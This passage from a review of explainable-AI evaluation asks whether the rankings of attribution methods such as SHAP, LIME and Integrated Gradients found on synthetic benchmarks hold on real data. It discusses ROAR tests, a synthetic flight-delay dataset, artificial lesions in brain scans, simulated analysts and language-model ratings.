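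**Helping people who have to act.** *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that implausible explanations are useless to people because they can't understand them. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may benefit more from explanations that fit their context and knowledge than from complete accounts of an algorithm. But it adds that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or factually true.

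Readers can understand an unexpected explanation if they recognize the feature it uses, even if they wouldn't have chosen that feature themselves. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* describes a model that distinguishes bees from flies partly by the flowers in the picture. Nobody would define a bee that way, and a heat map of the background may be baffling, but the label "flower" makes it clear what the model is doing.

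Familiar terms matter most when someone has to act on a single decision using what they already know, such as a loan officer whose applicant asks for a reason. Developers and scientists have time to investigate an unfamiliar feature, and may learn more from it than from a familiar one. But if the model uses payroll tax, an explanation that uses the word "tax" is more useful even to the loan officer, because replacing it with "income" wouldn't help them trace a mistake in the tax figure.

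## Do results from simple data hold for real data?

A bank that needs an explainer might look up which one did best on tables with known features. This helps only if the same explainer would also do best on the bank's own credit records. If two explainers both scored lower on real records but stayed in the same order, the bank would still choose correctly.

The order is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true features of the records. *AGOP-IxG* ran the same five explainers on its three synthetic datasets and on two real ones, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. For the real datasets it used a removal test called ROAR, which averages an explainer's local attributions into one global ranking of the columns. ROAR then replaces the values in the top 5% to 50% of columns with each column's mean, retrains the network and measures its accuracy. A faster drop in accuracy indicates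 a better ranking. The next table ranks the explainers by rank correlation with the true attributions on the synthetic datasets and by ROAR on the real ones.

| Explainer | Linear | Sparse and interaction | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

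The method that ranked first on the synthetic tables ranked last on Adult Income. But the rankings on the two real tables also differ (their rank correlation is −0.5), so results from one real table may not hold for another either.

The paper concludes that the explainers did about equally well on the real data, because their ROAR scores on Adult Income differ by only 1.7%. That percentage understates the differences, because the score is the area under the accuracy curve, and most of this area would remain whichever columns were removed. If accuracy had stayed at its original 81.5%, the area would have been 0.4075. The actual areas range from 0.3940 to 0.4005, which correspond to average accuracy losses of 2.7 and 1.4 percentage points, so removing columns in the order given by the best ranking lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as using the worst. Even the larger loss is small, probably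 because the retrained networks could use other columns. Adult Income has 104 columns after each categorical feature is split into yes-or-no columns, and a removed column can often be inferred from the others for the same feature.

The reversal may also come from the difference in measures rather than the difference in data. The synthetic scores evaluate explanations of single rows, while ROAR evaluates one ranking for the whole table. Running ROAR on the synthetic tables too would help separate these effects.

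### What simple tables leave out

Simple tables usually have few correlated columns, no missing values, only one type of column and no important causes outside the table. Of these, only correlation is known to change how explainers rank. When columns are independent, the exact values of marginal and conditional SHAP are the same, so a simple table can't show which is better. When columns are correlated, which is better depends on how the truth is defined. Liu and colleagues found that SHAPR, which uses conditional values, beat ordinary SHAP on correlated synthetic data. Carmichael and Scheirer found the opposite on house prices, where they took the truth from the model's terms.

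The labeling rule also affects how explainers rank, as LIME's fall from second place to last shows. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found a similar sensitivity in images. Its networks had near-perfect accuracy on seven types of reasoning, but the explainers' scores dropped sharply when the reasoning was complex. Replacing the black background with random pixels also lowered the worst scores. But a general drop in scores doesn't necessarily change the explainers' ranking.

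None of the studies discussed so far varies missing values, mixed column types or unmeasured causes while keeping everything else fixed, so their effect on the order of the explainers is unknown. An unmeasured cause could easily change that order. Suppose years in the job affects repayment and tends to rise with income, but the table has no column for it. A model will use income as a stand-in, and a faithful explainer will assign income more weight than the formula does. If researchers score that explainer against the formula, it could score lower than one that understates the model's use of income.

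Some of this simplicity is deliberate. The *OpenXAI* benchmark (2022) generates independent features so that any accurate model will follow the known ones. A redundant column such as payroll tax would break this guarantee. Making a table more realistic can therefore make its list of true features a less reliable guide to what the model uses. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers can often design data that share some properties of real observations and still know at least part of the correct explanation.

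### A synthetic copy of flight records

Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, made a synthetic copy of a European flight database, which they used to predict take-off delays. The original has 7.6 million rows and 42 features. Their procedure was:

1. Remove outliers and rows with missing values, and sort the remaining rows into six clusters with clearly different average delays.
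2. Pick 300 real rows at random from each cluster.
3. Make 100 copies of each row, adding random noise to the continuous columns but leaving categories, such as airport codes, unchanged. This gives 180,000 rows.
4. Give each copy a delay drawn at random from the range of its cluster.

The continuous columns kept roughly their original distributions, with an average divergence of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). This check covers one column at a time, so it doesn't show whether the copies preserve the relationships between columns. The copies also keep the airport codes and other categories of real flights, which limits how much privacy they provide.

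The fourth step creates a bigger problem for scoring explanations. Within a cluster, the delay is random. The columns help predict it only by showing which cluster a flight belongs to, and no formula gives the number of minutes each column added.

Islam and colleagues instead took their standard from a second model, which they call additive case-based reasoning, or AddCBR. They first trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, and recorded the overall importance w of each column. AddCBR then finds the three most similar flights, giving more weight to important columns, and averages their delays to get a prediction ŷ. It divides that prediction among the columns:

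credit for column j = ŷ × xⱼwⱼ / Σxₖwₖ

This division depends on the units. Suppose two columns have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the flight's values are 2 hours and 6 knots, and the predicted delay is 12 minutes. Multiplying each weight by its value gives 1.5 for both columns, so each gets 6 minutes. If the table recorded the 2 hours as 120 minutes, that column would get 11.8 minutes and the other 0.2. Importance weights are also never negative, so a column with positive values gets positive credit even if it shortens delays.

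SHAP agreed with AddCBR slightly more than LIME did, averaging 0.852 to LIME's 0.844 on a ranking score that emphasizes the top places and has a maximum of 1. The paper gives no score for random rankings, so it is hard to tell whether either result is good. Islam and colleagues also multiplied the values of important and unimportant columns by two to six and recorded how much XGBoost's predictions changed. Predictions changed by an average of 27.0% for SHAP's top five columns and 16.0% for its bottom five, compared with 20.8% and 18.2% for LIME's. This test is better evidence for SHAP than the ranking score because it doesn't use AddCBR's credits, but LIME did nearly as well in most individual clusters and better in one.

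Treating AddCBR as the truth assumes that it describes XGBoost correctly. The researchers support this assumption by showing that the two models' predictions never differed by more than 1.22 minutes. But models can make the same predictions from different columns, as the two loan models do. The researchers scored the explainers only on the synthetic flights, so the study doesn't show that SHAP would beat LIME on the original ones.

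### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Researchers can keep the real data and insert a signal that they control. In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) did this with brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They generated blobs from smoothed random noise and kept those that were either nearly round or very irregular. They added three to five blobs of one type at random places in each image, making them look like white matter hyperintensities, bright spots associated with aging and dementia. A network had to tell which type of blob an image contained, and the true features were the blobs' pixels.

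The score for an image with n lesion pixels was the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lay in a lesion. The scores varied widely between explainers and between images, even among the 2,371 images that every network classified correctly.

The researchers also compared networks first trained on everyday photographs with networks first trained to tell male from female brain scans. Among networks with similar accuracy, explanations were better for those first trained on brain scans. Training first on photographs especially worsened the explanations from Deconvolution, an explainer that passes a signal backward through the network. The ranking of explainers can therefore depend on a network's earlier training, even when the test images stay the same.

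Random placement encourages the network to use the lesions, much as the watermark experiments forced a model to use a known feature. But it doesn't force the network to use all of them. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so the network may need only one. If an image had four lesions of equal size and the network used one, an explainer that correctly highlighted only that lesion could score as low as 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues observed that heat maps generally missed some of the lesions, which could be a fault of the explainers or an accurate description of the network.

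The task is also less realistic than the scans. Doctors would want to separate healthy brains from damaged ones, but the researchers couldn't define the true features of a healthy brain, so they used round and irregular lesions instead. They acknowledge that this distinction has no direct physiological basis.

Gjølbye and colleagues come closest to testing transfer directly. They checked explainers against the pixels known to carry the signal, both in the simple XAI-TRIS images and in scans with artificial lesions. They conclude that their own method, PatternLocal, was consistently more reliable across the two, although its lead on the scans depended on the measure. Both tests use images with a planted signal, so even full agreement between them wouldn't show that explainers rank the same way on data whose true features are unknown.

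### A simulated analyst

Real experts are expensive, so Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) replaced them with a program in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*. They studied systems that flag unusual rows for an analyst to investigate. An explanation is an ordered list of features, which the analyst sees one at a time until confident that the row is a real anomaly. An explanation is better if the analyst needs fewer features.

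The researchers turned seven real tables into more than 10,000 test datasets by treating some classes or values as anomalies. They knew which rows were anomalies, so they could train random forests to recognize them. They trained a separate forest for each set of features because the simulated analyst has to judge a row from only the features shown so far.

Suppose the analyst lowers the estimated chance that a payment is normal to 0.60 after seeing the amount, to 0.25 after the location and to 0.08 after the time. The analyst then needs two features to decide at a threshold of 0.3, and three at 0.2 or 0.1. The study averages the number of features over these three thresholds, which gives 2.67.

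"Marginal" explainers start with the features whose values look most unusual, while "dropout" explainers start with the features whose removal makes the row look most normal. All of them beat random lists. The marginal explainers were significantly better than the dropout explainers on four of the seven tables and never significantly worse. On a separate table of network intrusions with 41 features, they needed close to one feature on average.

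An explainer's advantage on one detector may also disappear on another. Some explainers judged each feature separately, while others took account of the features already shown. With the real detector, this made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced the detector's scores with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the marginal explainer that took account of the features already shown often did better, sometimes by a lot.

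The method assumes that a random forest and a human analyst become confident from the same features. But a forest can learn statistical patterns from labeled examples that no person would notice, and an analyst may know why a certain payment is harmless. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only one simulated analyst and warn that a different one might change the results. Their score also covers only real anomalies, so an explainer that always shows the most suspicious-looking features would do well on it, even though it might persuade an analyst that a false alarm was real.

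### Real tables without true features

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares three explainers on 32 real tables and three kinds of model. Feature Ablation, the simplest explainer, replaces one column at a time with its average and records the change in the output. The researchers did not know the true features, so they measured other properties. Faithfulness here is how well the attributions agree with the changes in the prediction when features are altered. Selectivity measures how quickly the prediction falls as the top features are removed. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the row changes slightly.

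The next table gives the averages for the largest group of results, from models with F1 scores of 70% to 75%, on rows that all three models classified correctly.

| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
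| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

LIME ranks last on faithfulness and first on maximum sensitivity. Pereira and colleagues point out that Feature Ablation probably scores high on faithfulness because the method and the measure both work by replacing features. Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a method is good either, because a program that gave the same explanation for every row would have a sensitivity of zero.

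The study covers a much wider range of real tables than the others, but it doesn't isolate what makes them difficult. The researchers filled in missing values and split categories into separate columns before training. They conclude that the complexity of a dataset affects explanations more than the model's accuracy does. Their evidence includes a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads credit across them. Some of that correlation comes from the measure of spread itself, because its maximum rises with the number of features.

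Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from 1 to 7 in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or ordinary user. Its faithfulness ratings averaged 4.25 on synthetic data (9,504 ratings) and 3.84 on three real tables (484 ratings).

The ratings don't measure whether an explanation names the right features, so they don't show that explanations get worse on real data. GPT-5.4 saw a description of the task, the type of model and the name of the explainer, but it couldn't run the model. The choice of explainer accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have relied largely on what it already knew about each method. Its ratings barely correlated (−0.127) with the results of a test that removed the most important features.

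Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations of a single case. Across all the qualities rated, the people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5.4's. This suggests that GPT-5.4 can predict how explanations look to people, but people can find an unfaithful explanation convincing. Even if the ratings were accurate, a lower average across all explainers wouldn't show whether their ranking had changed.

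### Known features and experts on the same explainers

If explainers ranked in the same order when scored against known features and against experts' lists, each standard would support the other. None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison on the same data. Ribeiro and colleagues could have, because they tested their explainers on an artificial dataset as well as real spectra. But they scored the explanations for both against zones they considered plausible, so even the artificial data didn't provide a separate list of known features.

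The comparison is rare partly because the two standards need different data. An expert can't say whether x₃ matters in an invented table, because x₃ doesn't stand for anything. A table of real patients has columns an expert can interpret, but the true formula is unknown.

Oliveira and colleagues chose not to use expert annotations. They argue that experts can miss real patterns and mark irrelevant ones, and that medical opinion changes, as with current doubts about the role of certain protein deposits in dementia. They still consider experiments with annotated real data a valuable complement to their own.

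Researchers could use scans with artificial lesions to test explanations against both known features and expert knowledge. Radiologists could outline the lesions without seeing their true locations, and researchers could then score the same heat maps against the outlines and the known lesion pixels. Simulated fraud would allow a similar test on tabular data, because researchers could compare the fields that auditors find suspicious with the fields that the fraud changed.
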